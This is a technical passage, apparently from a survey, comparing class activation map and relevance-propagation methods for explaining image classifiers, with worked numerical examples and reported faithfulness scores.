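For Swin, hiding the object removed the background predictions in at least 53% of images. The pixels beneath those background cells had not changed, so the evidence must have come from the object. Attention can carry that evidence to background cells because it lets every patch use information from other patches. In such a network, a bright cell on the grass beside a dog doesn't prove that the network used the grass.

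Karjauv contrasts the transformers with the CNNs, whose background predictions were less frequent and fell less when the object disappeared. This is true of ResNet-50, but the rate of these predictions fell by more than half for EfficientNet and by three quarters for ResNet-18, a larger proportional drop than Swin's. CNNs also have large receptive fields in the last layer, so their background cells can respond to the object too.

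Some of the remaining background predictions are probably real uses of context. Swin still predicted "basketball" somewhere in the background in 96% of basketball images when the ball was hidden, and Karjauv noticed that such predictions often coincided with players and the court. These cells' predictions may well reflect the image content at their positions, and they reveal a possible shortcut.

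Covering the object can also create false predictions. In one photograph of a garden spider, ResNet-50 labelled the cells on the web "spider web" and those on the animal "garden spider". When Karjauv covered the spider, some web cells switched to "garden spider", as though the model were predicting the spider from its web. Karjauv then removed the spider with an image generator, and the cells correctly showed "spider web". Adding the same cover to this edited picture made some of them switch to "garden spider" again, so the cover was enough to cause the error, whatever its colour. This is a single photograph, but for 20 ImageNet classes hiding the object raised ResNet-50's rate of background predictions by 17.8 to 38.5 percentage points. The small overall drop for ResNet-50 may therefore combine larger drops for some classes with increases for others.

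### Adding up the features

At each position, CAM adds the contributions of all the feature maps. If one feature contributes +5 and another −5, the sum is 0, the same as at a position where no feature is active. Yet removing the first feature there would lower the class score by 5/N, and removing the second would raise it by 5/N. In the CAM for a medical scan, a region with equally strong evidence for and against a tumour would look the same as a region with no evidence.

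Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero after this sum, so a position with a total of −4 also looks the same as an empty one. LayerCAM keeps only positive gradients, which removes the negative contributions before the sum. It would therefore give the position with +5 and −5 a value of 5, although the two features together have no effect on the score.

Summing loses information even when the features agree. A value of 6 in the map may come from one feature, or from three features that respond to ears, whiskers and fur and contribute 2 each. Telling these cases apart requires the separate feature maps and a way to find out what each feature responds to.

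In *End-to-end Feature Alignment*, Farvardin and Chapman (2026) redesign the network to avoid cancellation in the last layer. Each class has about six non-negative feature maps of its own, and the class score is their average over all positions. The Grad-CAM map for a class is then proportional to the plain average of its feature maps. On 100 ImageNet classes, the network reached 81.8% accuracy, compared with 83.4% for a ResNet-18 trained in the standard way.

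The new network's maps can't show evidence against a class, a drawback that Farvardin and Chapman acknowledge. In their photograph of a shipping crate with a trash can nearby, methods that cover parts of the image could mark negative evidence, while the new network's maps showed only positive evidence. They suggest that this may be why the covering methods could raise the network's accuracy by removing a few pixels, while neither Grad-CAM nor the new maps could. The network also combines six maps into one, and features can still cancel in earlier layers, where weights can be negative.

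### Rescaling each map

Rescaling each heatmap to 0 to 1 hides how strong the evidence was, which can mislead comparisons between images. *Integrated feature analysis for deep learning interpretation and class activation maps* (Li, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2024) shows "dog" maps from a classifier that tells cats from dogs with 99% accuracy. A photograph of a cat got a stronger "dog" map than a correctly classified photograph of a dog.

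Their remedy is a common scale for the whole dataset. They collect the unscaled map values over many images and find the 10th percentile P10 (the value that 10% of them fall below) and the 90th percentile P90. Then they transform each value x with

scaled value = tanh(αx + β)

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1. The constants α and β depend only on P10 and P90 and are evidently meant to turn these two values into 0.1 and 0.9. The formula printed for β would give −0.9 and −0.1 instead, probably because of a misprint. For example, if P10 is 0 and P90 is 10, a peak of 16 becomes 0.98 and a peak of 0.16 becomes 0.12. A value of −2 becomes −0.17, so evidence against the class stays visible.

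Li and colleagues tested the scale on eight datasets by summing each map and correlating the sums with the class scores. They tested both Grad-CAM and a version with a separate gradient at each position, as in HiResCAM. The table gives the correlations for four of the datasets.

| Dataset | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM, common scale | HiResCAM | HiResCAM, common scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.892 | 0.999 | 0.891 | 0.999 |
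| Cats and dogs | 0.754 | 0.995 | 0.686 | 0.999 |
| Arthritis MRI | 0.704 | 0.763 | 0.457 | 0.999 |
| Handwritten digits | −0.678 | −0.811 | 0.545 | 0.999 |

The correlations near 1 are weaker evidence than they look. When a map splits the class score exactly, its unscaled total follows the score by construction, so using a common scale mostly restores a relation that the usual rescaling had removed. The test also doesn't measure where the map is bright, so a uniform grey rectangle whose brightness equalled the class score would get a correlation of 1.

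For the digits, putting the maps on a common scale makes Grad-CAM's correlation more negative. The classifier was a small transformer. Li and colleagues blame the averaging of gradients, which they consider unsuitable for images whose digits usually appear in the centre. A common scale can't correct wrong channel weights, but it can make them easier to notice.

Even a correct map on a common scale reflects the class score, not the network's confidence. The probability of "web" also depends on the scores of all the other classes. With a score of 4, "web" is more probable than "spider" if "spider" scores 3, but much less probable if "spider" scores 10.

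### Evidence that similar classes share

A map for one class includes evidence that supports other classes just as much. The network's probabilities depend only on the differences between class scores, so adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the probabilities. Suppose a feature at the top left of the spider photograph raises the local scores of all classes by 10. The map for "web" becomes 14, 4, 4, 4, with its brightest spot on the spider. The class scores are now 6.5 for "web" and 5.5 for "spider", still 1 apart, and all the probabilities are unchanged.

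Subtracting one class's map from the other's removes this effect. "Web" minus "spider" is −5, 3, 3, 3 with or without the extra feature, and the mean of these values, 1, is the margin by which "web" wins. Unlike the map for "web" alone, the difference also shows that the top left position counted towards "spider".

Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Finer-CAM*, use such differences to explain how a network separates similar classes. They replace Grad-CAM's target y^c with

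y^c − γy^d

where d is a similar class and γ sets the strength of the comparison. Because gradients of a sum add up, the new channel weight is α^c_k − γα^d_k. The method needs no example image of class d, only the network's score for it.

Their example is the Blue Grosbeak, a blue bird that resembles another species, the Grandala, except for the colour of its wings. The blue body raises the scores of both species, so their Grad-CAM maps are nearly identical. In an invented numerical example, the body feature has a weight of 3 for both species, the wing feature has a weight of 2 for the grosbeak and 0 for the Grandala, and each feature has an activation of 4 at its own position. The grosbeak's map is then 12 on the body and 8 on the wing. With γ = 0.6, the body falls to 4.8 and the wing stays at 8, while with γ = 1 the body falls to 0.

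Zhang and colleagues use γ = 0.6 by default and average over three similar classes. This setting shows details more clearly, but 40% of any evidence the classes share equally remains. The method again sets negative values to zero at the end, so a standard Finer-CAM map for "web" would not show that the spider's position counted against that class.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on photographs of birds and cars, using a linear classifier on top of CLIP, a network pretrained on images and text. Ordinary deletion scores hardly changed on the two bird datasets. The area under the deletion curve fell from 0.079 with Grad-CAM to 0.076 with their method on Birds-525, and stayed at 0.024 on CUB. They consider this test unsuitable because it doesn't measure the effect on the most similar class. They instead masked the top 5% of pixels and measured how much more the probability of the target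 class fell than that of the most similar class. This relative drop rose from 0.174 to 0.192 on Birds-525 and from 0.101 to 0.112 on CUB.

The second measure rewards the contrast that Finer-CAM computes, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that comparing with the second most likely class optimises it directly. Comparing with that class alone gave a relative drop of 0.198 on Birds-525. Comparing with the fourth most likely class gave 0.174, the same as making no comparison. The results support using Finer-CAM to explain why the network chose one species over another particular one, but they don't show that its maps are more faithful in general.

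Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, choose the comparison classes from the network's past mistakes. For each target class, they find the three classes that the network most often confuses with it on a validation set. They average the gradients of those three class scores into one long list of numbers, ḡ, and remove from the target's gradient g everything that points in the same direction:

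g′ = g − λḡ, with λ = ⟨g, ḡ⟩ / ‖ḡ‖²

Here ⟨g, ḡ⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖ḡ‖² is the sum of the squared entries of ḡ. To make the map, CASE multiplies g′ by the activations, sums over the feature maps and removes negative values. Since g′ is the gradient of the target score minus λ times the average comparison score, CASE is close to Finer-CAM with a strength that the formula sets. If the target and comparison gradients were nearly parallel, almost nothing of g′ would remain, but Williamson and colleagues found no instance of this in 4,774 maps.

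They first tested whether maps depend on the class. For each ImageNet photograph that a network classified correctly, they made one map for the most likely class and one for the second most likely, then measured how far the top 5% of pixels overlapped. A method passed if its median overlap was significantly below 50%. Grad-CAM passed on only one of four networks, DenseNet-201, and failed there too when they used the final normalisation layer before pooling. CASE passed on all four networks and on both DenseNet layers.

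A low overlap is not always correct, though. If the photograph shows one dog and the two most likely classes are both dog breeds, the network may use the same pixels for both. Two random maps would also pass the test easily, because they would overlap by only about 5%. CASE has an advantage on this test, because the second most likely class will often be among those whose shared evidence it removes.

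The second test checked whether the highlighted pixels affected the network's prediction. Williamson and colleagues masked the top 5% and measured the average fall in the predicted class's probability. On ResNet-50 and DenseNet-201, CASE did not differ significantly from any of the five other methods. On ConvNeXt, it produced a larger fall than Ablation-CAM and LayerCAM but did not differ significantly from the other three.

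CASE did worse on VGG-19. Masking its pixels lowered the probability by 0.132 on average, compared with 0.154 for LayerCAM and 0.147 for Score-CAM, and both differences were statistically significant. The paper's text also lists Grad-CAM++ as beating CASE there, but its results table gives Grad-CAM++ only 0.102. Williamson and colleagues explain CASE's weaker result by noting that features shared by several classes can matter more to the network's confidence than the features that set one class apart. They recommend CASE for finding what separates two plausible classes, and other methods, on some networks, for finding the pixels that most affect confidence.

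### Averaging maps over many images

Averaging maps over a dataset to see a network's general behaviour loses further information. If cats appear on the left in half of the photographs and on the right in the other half, the average map is moderately bright on both sides, although no single map looks like that. If each map is scaled separately, a photograph with almost no evidence for the class counts as much as one with strong evidence.

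Li and colleagues discard the positions of activations to avoid mixing up different places. For each feature and class, they add up the weighted activations within each image and average the totals over the dataset. On ImageNet, keeping only the top 25% of features by this measure lowered a network's accuracy from 70.6% to 68.9%, while keeping only the other 75% lowered it to 3.4%. The average therefore identified features that the network needed. With only the top 5% of features, accuracy fell from 98.5% to 96.2% on cats and dogs, but from 76.4% to 64.2% on breast ultrasound images.

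Such an average can't distinguish a feature that contributes 1 to every image from one that contributes 100 to one image in every hundred and nothing to the rest. Li and colleagues point out that rare but very large activations can rank highly for this reason, and suggest that the spread of the values could also be informative.

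## Why the maps get worse at earlier layers

A map from the last convolutional layer is coarse, while earlier layers have higher resolution. In VGG-16, the feature maps after the second pooling layer have 56 by 56 positions, sixteen times as many as those of the last convolutional layer. *Rethinking Class Activation Maps for Segmentation* (2023) notes that such shallow feature maps hold higher-resolution information about the object, but with more noise.

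When Selvaraju and colleagues introduced Grad-CAM, they found that noise dominated the maps from earlier layers. They made maps for "tiger cat" from successive convolutional layers of AlexNet and VGG-16, and localisation got steadily worse in layers closer to the input image. In a 200-layer ResNet, Grad-CAM located the cat and the dog using the last group of blocks, but failed with earlier groups, which have finer grids.

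These observations rest on a few pictures, but Qiu, Jin and Zhang (2023) measured the decline on 2,000 ImageNet images with VGG-16 in *Empowering CAM-Based Methods with Capability to Generate Fine-Grained and High-Faithfulness Explanations*. They kept the half of the pixels with the highest map values, blurred the rest, and recorded the Average Drop, the average percentage by which the probability of the class fell (a rise counts as zero). With Grad-CAM, the drop was 44.5% for maps taken after the fourth pooling layer, 72.9% after the third and 83.8% after the second.

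### One weight for every edge in the picture

Filters near the image respond to edges, colours and textures, which can occur anywhere. A late feature map that responds to cat ears is active mainly on ears, so a single weight may describe it fairly well. An early feature map that responds to vertical edges is active on the cat's whiskers and also on every post of the fence behind it. Suppose it has an activation of 2 at one whisker and at three fence posts, and the later layers treat the whisker as evidence for "cat" and the posts as weak evidence against it:

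| Position | Activation | Gradient | Grad-CAM | Gradient × activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisker | 2 | 5 | 1 | 10 |
| Each fence post | 2 | −1 | 1 | −2 |

The average gradient over the four positions is 0.5, which is far from the gradient at any of them, so Grad-CAM marks the fence as strongly as the whisker.

At early layers, this error affects ResNet and other pooled networks too, because several layers lie between the activations and the pooling step. Those layers combine each edge with its surroundings, so the same edge can have different effects in different places.

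### When the gradient is zero and the feature still matters

HiResCAM's separate gradients would distinguish the whisker from the fence. But after the second pooling layer of VGG-16, the signal still passes through eleven layers that end in ReLU, so HiResCAM's guarantee doesn't apply and a gradient can be a poor guide to the effect of removing an activation.

Lucas, Lerma and colleagues (2022), in *RSI-Grad-CAM*, illustrate this with the function

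f(a) = 1 − max(0, 1 − a)

At a = 2, the output is 1 and the gradient is 0, since f is flat for every a above 1. The gradient times the activation is therefore also 0, yet setting a to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0. The term max(0, 1 − a) acts like a hidden unit that responds when a feature is missing and counts against the class. Once a reaches 1, the unit is off, and increasing a further doesn't change the output.

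This is called saturation. Computing gradients of the raw class score instead of the probability avoids saturation at the network's output, but Lucas and colleagues point out that it can still occur in any layer.

The product of gradient and activation can also be too large, as it was for the score max(0, A_1 + A_2 − 5) in the discussion of HiResCAM. At an early layer, it can therefore overestimate or underestimate an activation's contribution. The gradients also become noisy as they pass back through many layers, and may differ sharply between neighbouring positions. Qiu and colleagues attribute the speckled look of maps that use a separate gradient at each position to these "shattered" gradients.

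### Score-CAM

Some methods avoid gradients by making a change and measuring its effect on the class score. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Score-CAM*, justified this approach with a problem they call false confidence. They took three feature maps to which Grad-CAM had given the weights 0.035, 0.027 and 0.021, and used each to mask the image, leaving visible only the places where the feature was active. The feature map that highlighted the head had the highest weight, but its masked image raised the class score the least.

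This example is weaker evidence against Grad-CAM than it appears. Grad-CAM multiplies the weight by the activation, so a feature map with a large weight and small activations should contribute little. Wang and colleagues rescale every feature map to between 0 and 1 before using it as a mask, so the comparison no longer reflects the size of the activations.

Their remedy turns the masking test into a way to set the weights:

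1. Enlarge each feature map to the size of the image and rescale it to the range from 0 to 1.
2. Multiply the image by it and run the network on the result.
3. Subtract the class score of a baseline image, such as a black one.
4. Convert the differences into positive weights that add up to 1, using the softmax function.
5. Add up the weighted feature maps and set negative values to zero.

Score-CAM's weights are all positive, so if the feature maps come from a ReLU layer, step 5 removes nothing. Score-CAM then can't show evidence against a class or subtract it from the evidence in favour.

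In their test on 2,000 ImageNet images, again keeping half of the pixels, the Average Drop was 31.5% for Score-CAM and 47.8% for Grad-CAM. The test resembles the procedure that sets Score-CAM's weights, since both measure how well the network recognises a partly hidden image. The advantage disappeared in a later comparison in *Poly-cam*, where Englebert, Cornu and De Vleeschouwer (2024) subtracted the area under the deletion curve from the area under the insertion curve, so that higher is better. Both methods scored 0.40 on VGG-16, while on ResNet-50 Score-CAM scored 0.34 and Grad-CAM 0.35.

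*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) gives another, more general reason to be careful with the Average Drop. It tested several metrics on artificial images in which the right answer was supposedly known. Each image had a geometric shape on a crowded background that gave no clue to the class. The Average Drop agreed least with the true position of the shape. In the paper's version of the metric, a map with the value 1 everywhere gets a perfect score, because it hides nothing. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping a fixed half of the pixels, so their result still counts as evidence, though it is weaker than it looked.

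Score-CAM's maps also get worse at earlier layers. It still gives each feature map a single weight, and a mask made from an edge detector leaves edges visible all over the image, so the resulting score doesn't separate the effect of a whisker from that of a fence. Qiu and colleagues found that Score-CAM's Average Drop rose from 32.6% after the fourth pooling layer to 57.1% after the second. These drops are smaller than Grad-CAM's at the same depths but follow the same trend.

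Score-CAM is also slow, because it runs the network 512 times for the last convolutional layer of VGG-16. Englebert and colleagues measured about 1.5 seconds per image on a graphics card with 8 GB of memory. IS-CAM and SS-CAM, two variants that average over many disturbed or interpolated inputs, took 13 and 47 seconds. Neither did better than Score-CAM on the insertion and deletion tests.

### Ablation-CAM and features that stand in for each other

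Masking the image changes all the feature maps at once, so Score-CAM's weights reflect the effects of image regions as much as those of features. Ablation-CAM measures a feature's effect more directly by deleting one feature map at a time inside the network. For the saturated function above, this gives the correct answer of 1.

Removing one feature at a time fails when two features can replace each other. Take

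f(a, b) = 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b)

with a = b = 2. The output is 1, and it stays at 1 if either feature disappears, so both get a weight of zero. Removing both lowers the output to 0. Trained networks often have several feature maps that respond to similar things, so this is a realistic worry.

A partial remedy is to switch off similar feature maps together. FD-CAM does this, and so does the fastest version of Englebert and colleagues' method, which groups each feature map with the most similar 5% in its layer. Ablation-CAM++ also forms groups, but mainly to save time, according to Eshghi and colleagues' review. In all these variants, switching off an early edge detector still removes its edges from the whole image, and the fall in the score can't be divided among the individual edges.

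### Adding up gradients along a path

Another way to handle saturation is to measure the gradient at many points between a baseline and the actual image. Integrated gradients, originally a method for input pixels, averages these gradients and multiplies the average by the feature's total change. For f(a) and a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 as a rises from 0 to 1, and 0 as a rises from 1 to 2. The average is 0.5, and 0.5 × 2 = 1, which is the change in the output. For f(a, b), the two features share the credit, with 0.5 each.

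At a hidden layer, with baseline activations B^k_ij and m steps, the contribution of one activation is

(A^k_ij − B^k_ij) × (1/m) Σ_ℓ ∂y^c/∂A^k_ij (at step ℓ)

With enough steps, these contributions add up to the difference in class score between the image and the baseline. This is an advantage over plain gradients, which don't guarantee this when nonlinear layers follow.

Lucas and colleagues describe two ways to combine the idea with Grad-CAM. Integrated Grad-CAM makes a Grad-CAM map for each of a series of images that fade in from the baseline, and averages the maps. Their own method, RSI-Grad-CAM, uses the same series. For each activation, it multiplies the gradient by the activation's change at every step and adds up the results, then uses these totals to compute one weight per feature map. They report better focused and numerically more stable maps than Grad-CAM's. Both methods fix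 the saturation, but they still average over positions because they use one weight per feature map (in Integrated Grad-CAM, one per step).

The recommended number of steps for integrated gradients is 50 to 200, and each needs a forward and a backward pass. The result also depends on the baseline. A black image is a plausible choice for an input without features, but Lucas and colleagues have no general answer for which activations of a hidden layer could represent the absence of a feature. A black image may produce nonzero activations, and a straight line between two sets of activations may pass through combinations that no image would produce.

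### LayerCAM

LayerCAM, from 2021, avoids the averaging by weighting each activation by its own gradient, if that is positive:

LayerCAM^c_ij = max(0, Σ_k max(0, ∂y^c/∂A^k_ij) × A^k_ij)

In the example with the fence, the whisker gets 10 and the posts get 0. LayerCAM can also combine maps from several layers by taking the highest value at each pixel, after rescaling the early maps, which would otherwise be too faint.

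Qiu and colleagues compared LayerCAM with other methods, including their own FG-CAM, at three depths of VGG-16. The table gives the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve, with blurred pixels as the replacement.

| Method | After 4th pooling (14 × 14) | After 3rd (28 × 28) | After 2nd (56 × 56) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.285 | 0.109 | 0.064 |
| Score-CAM | 0.394 | 0.255 | 0.214 |
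| LayerCAM | 0.466 | 0.448 | 0.429 |
| FG-CAM, starting from Score-CAM | 0.480 | 0.472 | 0.468 |
| FG-CAM, starting from Grad-CAM | 0.506 | 0.498 | 0.494 |

LayerCAM loses only 8% of its score from the fourth pooling layer to the second, while Grad-CAM loses more than three quarters. This is good evidence that the single weight per feature map causes most of Grad-CAM's decline in this network. LayerCAM still uses gradients, so it would give the saturated activation a value of zero. It also discards negative gradients, which are common at early layers.

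LayerCAM does better at early layers in most later comparisons. Domeniconi and colleagues used their own metric, ARCC, to rate maps from the shallowest stage of four networks. LayerCAM beat Score-CAM and Grad-CAM++ on VGG-11, ResNet-18 and ConvNeXt-Tiny, but on Swin-Tiny, a transformer, Score-CAM scored higher, 0.41 to 0.30.

It is less clear whether the extra detail improves on an ordinary map from the last layer. Englebert and colleagues compared LayerCAM, fused across layers, with Grad-CAM at the last layer. On VGG-16, LayerCAM scored 0.44 and Grad-CAM scored 0.40, but both scored 0.35 on ResNet-50.

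### FG-CAM

FG-CAM (fine-grained CAM) makes no new map at the early layer. It starts with a deep map and works out, one layer at a time, which earlier activations produced it. At the last convolutional layer it computes α^c_k A^k_ij as Grad-CAM or Score-CAM would, but keeps the feature maps separate. It then divides the importance of each activation among the activations in the previous layer that raised it:

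I_i = Σ_j [x_i w⁺_ij / Σ_i′ x_i′ w⁺_i′j] × I_j

Here I_j is the importance of activation j in the later layer, x_i is an activation in the earlier layer, and w⁺_ij is the weight between them, with negative weights replaced by zero. Qiu and colleagues took this rule from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older family of methods. At the target layer, FG-CAM adds up the feature maps and removes negative values.

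Suppose activation j has an importance of 6 and receives inputs of 2, 1 and 3 through weights of 1, 2 and −1. The products are 2, 2 and −3. The rule gives the first two inputs 3 each and the third nothing, so the total stays at 6. Unlike a weighted sum of feature maps, this calculation uses the parameters between the layers. It doesn't fully account for them, because the third input lowered the activation from 4 to 1 and the result doesn't show this.

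FG-CAM has the highest scores in the table at every depth. Its scores hardly change as the grid gets finer, which Qiu and colleagues present as an advantage, but this also means that the added detail did little to make the map more faithful on this test. The score of the Grad-CAM version rose only from 0.506 on the 14 by 14 grid to 0.521 at the image's full resolution of 224 by 224 pixels.

A version that removes noise shows the gap between sharpness and faithfulness more clearly. Before refining the map, it keeps only the strongest tenth of the patterns that the feature maps share (the largest singular values). For maps taken after the second pooling layer, this raised the share of the map inside the object's bounding box from 51% to 65%, but slightly lowered the insertion-minus-deletion score, from 0.494 to 0.486.

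Qiu and colleagues tested FG-CAM only on VGG-16, where Grad-CAM's averaged weights can be wrong even at the last layer. FG-CAM inherits those weights, and Qiu and colleagues warn that noise from the single weights spreads as the resolution rises.

Qiu and colleagues compared all the methods at the same depth, which is fair in one respect. Rao and colleagues argue that a map of the last layer has an easier task than a map of the input, because it explains only a fraction of the network. They found that some apparent differences between attribution methods vanished when they compared the methods at the same layer. But Qiu and colleagues' tables leave out the unrefined map FG-CAM starts from, so someone choosing a map for a classifier can't use them to check whether FG-CAM beats it.

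### Poly-CAM

Poly-CAM does include this comparison. Englebert and colleagues designed it to gain resolution without gradients. It begins with a map of the last layer and doubles the resolution at each step back towards the image:

P_l = LNorm(M_l) × enlarged P_(l+1)

M_l is the weighted sum of the feature maps in layer l, and P_(l+1) is the result from the layer after it. LNorm divides each value of M_l by the mean of its block, usually 2 by 2 positions, and multiplies it by the corresponding value of P_(l+1). For example, if a deep cell has a value of 10 and the four early positions beneath it have the values 0, 0, 1 and 3, their mean is 1, so the result is 0, 0, 10 and 30, which has a mean of 10 again. (This ignores the smoothing that comes from enlarging P_(l+1).) The result would be the same if all four early values were a hundred times larger. The deep layer therefore sets how bright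 each region is, and the early layer affects only where the brightness goes within it.

Englebert and colleagues set the weights by showing each feature's region alone, by hiding it, or by combining the two. The combined version scored 0.46 on VGG-16 and 0.39 on ResNet-50, modest gains over Grad-CAM's 0.40 and 0.35. Zoom-CAM, which fuses gradients and activations from many layers, matched the 0.46 on VGG-16, and RISE, which covers the image with thousands of random masks, matched the 0.39 on ResNet-50.

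On VGG-16, showing each region alone took 4.3 seconds per image, because the method needs one run for each of the 1,472 feature maps in five layers. The combined version took 8.5 seconds. Switching off groups of similar feature maps inside the network cut the time to 1.5 seconds and scored 0.43 on VGG-16 and 0.39 on ResNet-50.

Poly-CAM's maps look more impressive than its scores. In a test on photographs of stone tiles, it traced the scratches on a damaged tile and small residues on a glued one, while Score-CAM highlighted wide areas. Poly-CAM also traced dark veins on an intact tile that the network had classified as broken. Englebert and colleagues conclude that the network mistook the veins for fractures.

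It is plausible that the network used the fine details Poly-CAM highlights, but the map can't establish this. Early feature maps respond to high-contrast lines whatever their meaning, and each has a single weight. Where a cell in the deep map is bright, Poly-CAM tends to outline the strongest lines in the area it covers, including lines the network did not use. Englebert and colleagues tested whether their maps were just edge drawings by randomising the network's parameters layer by layer, starting at the output, and the maps did change. But randomising the last layers already changes the deep map by which Poly-CAM multiplies everything else, so this test provides little evidence about the fine detail.

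The local normalisation also strongly affects what the map highlights. Without it, the maps shrank to a few high-contrast spots such as eyes and beaks. Nothing in the network's computation determines which version is right. Englebert and colleagues regard visual inspection as the gold standard for comparing methods, but it has the same weakness as measuring overlap with the object.

They also found that hiding regions gave more weight to the background than showing them alone, presumably because background isn't enough to recognise the class by itself but helps when the object is also visible. A single map can't show both how well a region identifies the class on its own and how much it helps alongside the rest of the image.

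### Adding and multiplying maps from many layers

Two methods from 2026 combine existing maps from different layers by simple arithmetic. *Combi-CAM* (Faget, Lisani and Colom, 2026) enlarges the Grad-CAM maps from all 32 blocks of an EfficientNet-B4 to the size of the image and adds them up. The network estimates where a photograph was taken. For an aerial view of Paris, Grad-CAM highlighted the Eiffel Tower only from block 22 onwards, and the map from the last block was broad and vague. For a photograph of a replica of the tower in Madrid, the network wrongly predicted Paris, and the combined map was brightest on the tower's structure.

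Faget and colleagues compared the peak values of the unscaled maps, because maps that have been rescaled separately can't be compared between blocks. The peak was highest in block 22 and much lower in the last block, so they infer that blocks 22 to 29 contributed more to the decision than the last block did.

The map for block 22 can have a higher peak than the map for the last block without block 22 contributing more to the output. The blocks run one after another, so block 22 affects the output only through the last block. If the contributions in two layers add up to the same score, the layer that spreads them over more positions has the lower peak, and Faget and colleagues observe that the maps do spread out with depth. Adding up the maps, as Combi-CAM does, also counts the same evidence again at every block it passes through. So far, the support for Combi-CAM is a handful of example images,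 with no faithfulness scores.

RefineCAM, by Domeniconi and colleagues, has stronger evidence. It multiplies the map of an early layer by the maps of all the selected deeper layers, so a pixel stays bright only if it is bright in every map. It works with any CAM-style method, but it can't restore a region that is missing from one of the maps.

Domeniconi and colleagues tested it on 1,000 ImageNet images with ARCC, a score that combines three quantities: how much more the class probability falls after removing the most important pixels than after removing the least important ones, how similar the map stays when recomputed on the masked image, and how little of the image the map highlights. Higher scores are better. The table shows the ARCC of the shallowest map before and after refinement. ShapleyCAM derives its weights from a game-theoretic rule for sharing credit, and Guided Grad-CAM multiplies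 a Grad-CAM map by a map of pixel gradients.

| Method | VGG-11 | ResNet-18 | Swin-Tiny | ConvNeXt-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.22 → 0.27 | 0.37 → 0.51 | 0.15 → 0.07 | 0.47 → 0.65 |
| LayerCAM | 0.28 → 0.29 | 0.52 → 0.55 | 0.30 → 0.27 | 0.58 → 0.64 |
| Score-CAM | 0.24 → 0.29 | 0.37 → 0.54 | 0.41 → 0.50 | 0.34 → 0.35 |
| ShapleyCAM | 0.44 → 0.49 | 0.42 → 0.57 | 0.28 → 0.09 | 0.42 → 0.48 |
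| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.42 → 0.37 | 0.51 → 0.44 | 0.28 → 0.19 | 0.39 → 0.36 |

Refinement helped in 13 of the 20 cases. It helped least on Swin-Tiny, where it made four of the five methods worse, and it made Guided Grad-CAM worse on every network. LayerCAM, which was already fairly good at shallow layers, gained little.

Some of the improvement was to be expected, because multiplying numbers between 0 and 1 makes the weaker parts of a map fainter, and ARCC gives higher scores to maps that highlight less. The comparison again leaves out the ordinary map from the last layer. Domeniconi and colleagues used their artificial images, where the position of the shape is known, to choose among the metrics, but tested RefineCAM only on ImageNet. Even for the artificial images, they have to assume that a network uses the whole shape, although it might recognise a triangle by one corner.

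All these ways of fusing layers lose information about the individual layers. Suppose an early layer's map of two positions is (1, 0) and a late layer's is (0, 1), so they disagree completely. Adding them, as Combi-CAM does, gives (1, 1), the same as for two maps of (0.5, 0.5) that agree. Multiplying them gives (0, 0), the same as for two maps that are both (0, 0). LayerCAM's maximum gives (1, 1), the same as for two maps that are both (1, 1). The fused map alone doesn't show at which depth a highlighted position mattered.

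Keeping the maps separate would still not show how one layer acts on the next. In one network, an edge with an activation of 2 might contribute 6 to the score for "cat" through a single later unit that responds to whiskers. In another, the same edge might contribute 10 through the whisker unit and −4 through a unit that responds to wire. A map that adds up all contributions has a 6 at the edge in both networks. If the later units lie at the same position, the next layer's map also has a 6 there in both networks.

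## Methods that carry the class score back through every layer

A weighted sum of feature maps leaves out the weights that connect one layer to the next. Some attribution methods use those weights to trace the class score backwards, dividing it at each layer among the activations that produced it, until they reach a chosen layer or the pixels.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), from 2015, calls each activation's part of the class score its relevance. An activation j in one layer passes its relevance R_j back to the activations i that feed it, in shares s_ij:

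R_i = Σ_j s_ij R_j

For each j, the shares add up to 1. Adding up the relevance of the whole earlier layer therefore gives

Σ_i R_i = Σ_j R_j Σ_i s_ij = Σ_j R_j

This is the conservation rule. If it holds at every layer, the relevance of all the pixels adds up to the class score.

Conservation does not determine how a unit's relevance is divided among its inputs, and LRP has several rules for dividing it. Suppose a unit without a bias receives an activation of 3 through a weight of 2 and an activation of 2 through a weight of −1. The products are 6 and −2, so the unit's activation is 4. Let its relevance also be 4.

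- The zero rule divides the relevance in proportion to the products.
- The positive rule ignores negative weights. Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida (2019), in *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, use it for layers with ReLU, and FG-CAM uses it too.
- The α2β1 rule distributes twice the relevance among the positive products and takes away the same relevance once from the negative ones.

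| | First input | Second input | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero rule | 6 | −2 | 4 |
| Positive rule | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| α2β1 rule | 8 | −4 | 4 |
| Fall in activation if removed | 4 | −2 | 2 |

All three rules conserve the total, but they differ on whether the second input counted against the class, and by how much. Removing the inputs one at a time doesn't show which rule is right, because the positive rule matches the effect of removing the first input and the zero rule matches the effect of removing the second.

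In a ReLU network, the zero rule gives the gradient times the activation at every layer if each bias counts as one more input. An active unit's activation then equals the sum of its weighted inputs, so the rule becomes R_i = a_i Σ_j w_ij (R_j/a_j), where a_i is the activation of unit i. The ratio R/a passes backwards through the weights exactly as a gradient does. Stopping at the last feature maps and summing over them gives HiResCAM. The biases receive part of the relevance in this version, so the relevance of the inputs alone no longer adds up to the class score.

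The zero rule tends to produce noisy maps at the pixel level. According to Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025) in *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, researchers first chose other rules largely by looking at the results, and later confirmed the choice with measurements on natural photographs. Researchers now use different rules in different layers, which gives sparse maps with clear object outlines. But a rule that gives a clear outline isn't necessarily more faithful, for the same reason that overlap with the object is a poor measure of faithfulness.

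### Maps that look the same for every class

Iwana and colleagues found that LRP often highlights whatever stands out in a photograph. When they applied LRP to VGG-16's "zebra" score for pictures with other animals, it also marked those animals and parts of the background. One reason is that LRP starts from the target class alone, so a unit that raises the scores of two classes equally gets high relevance for both, even though it doesn't help tell them apart.

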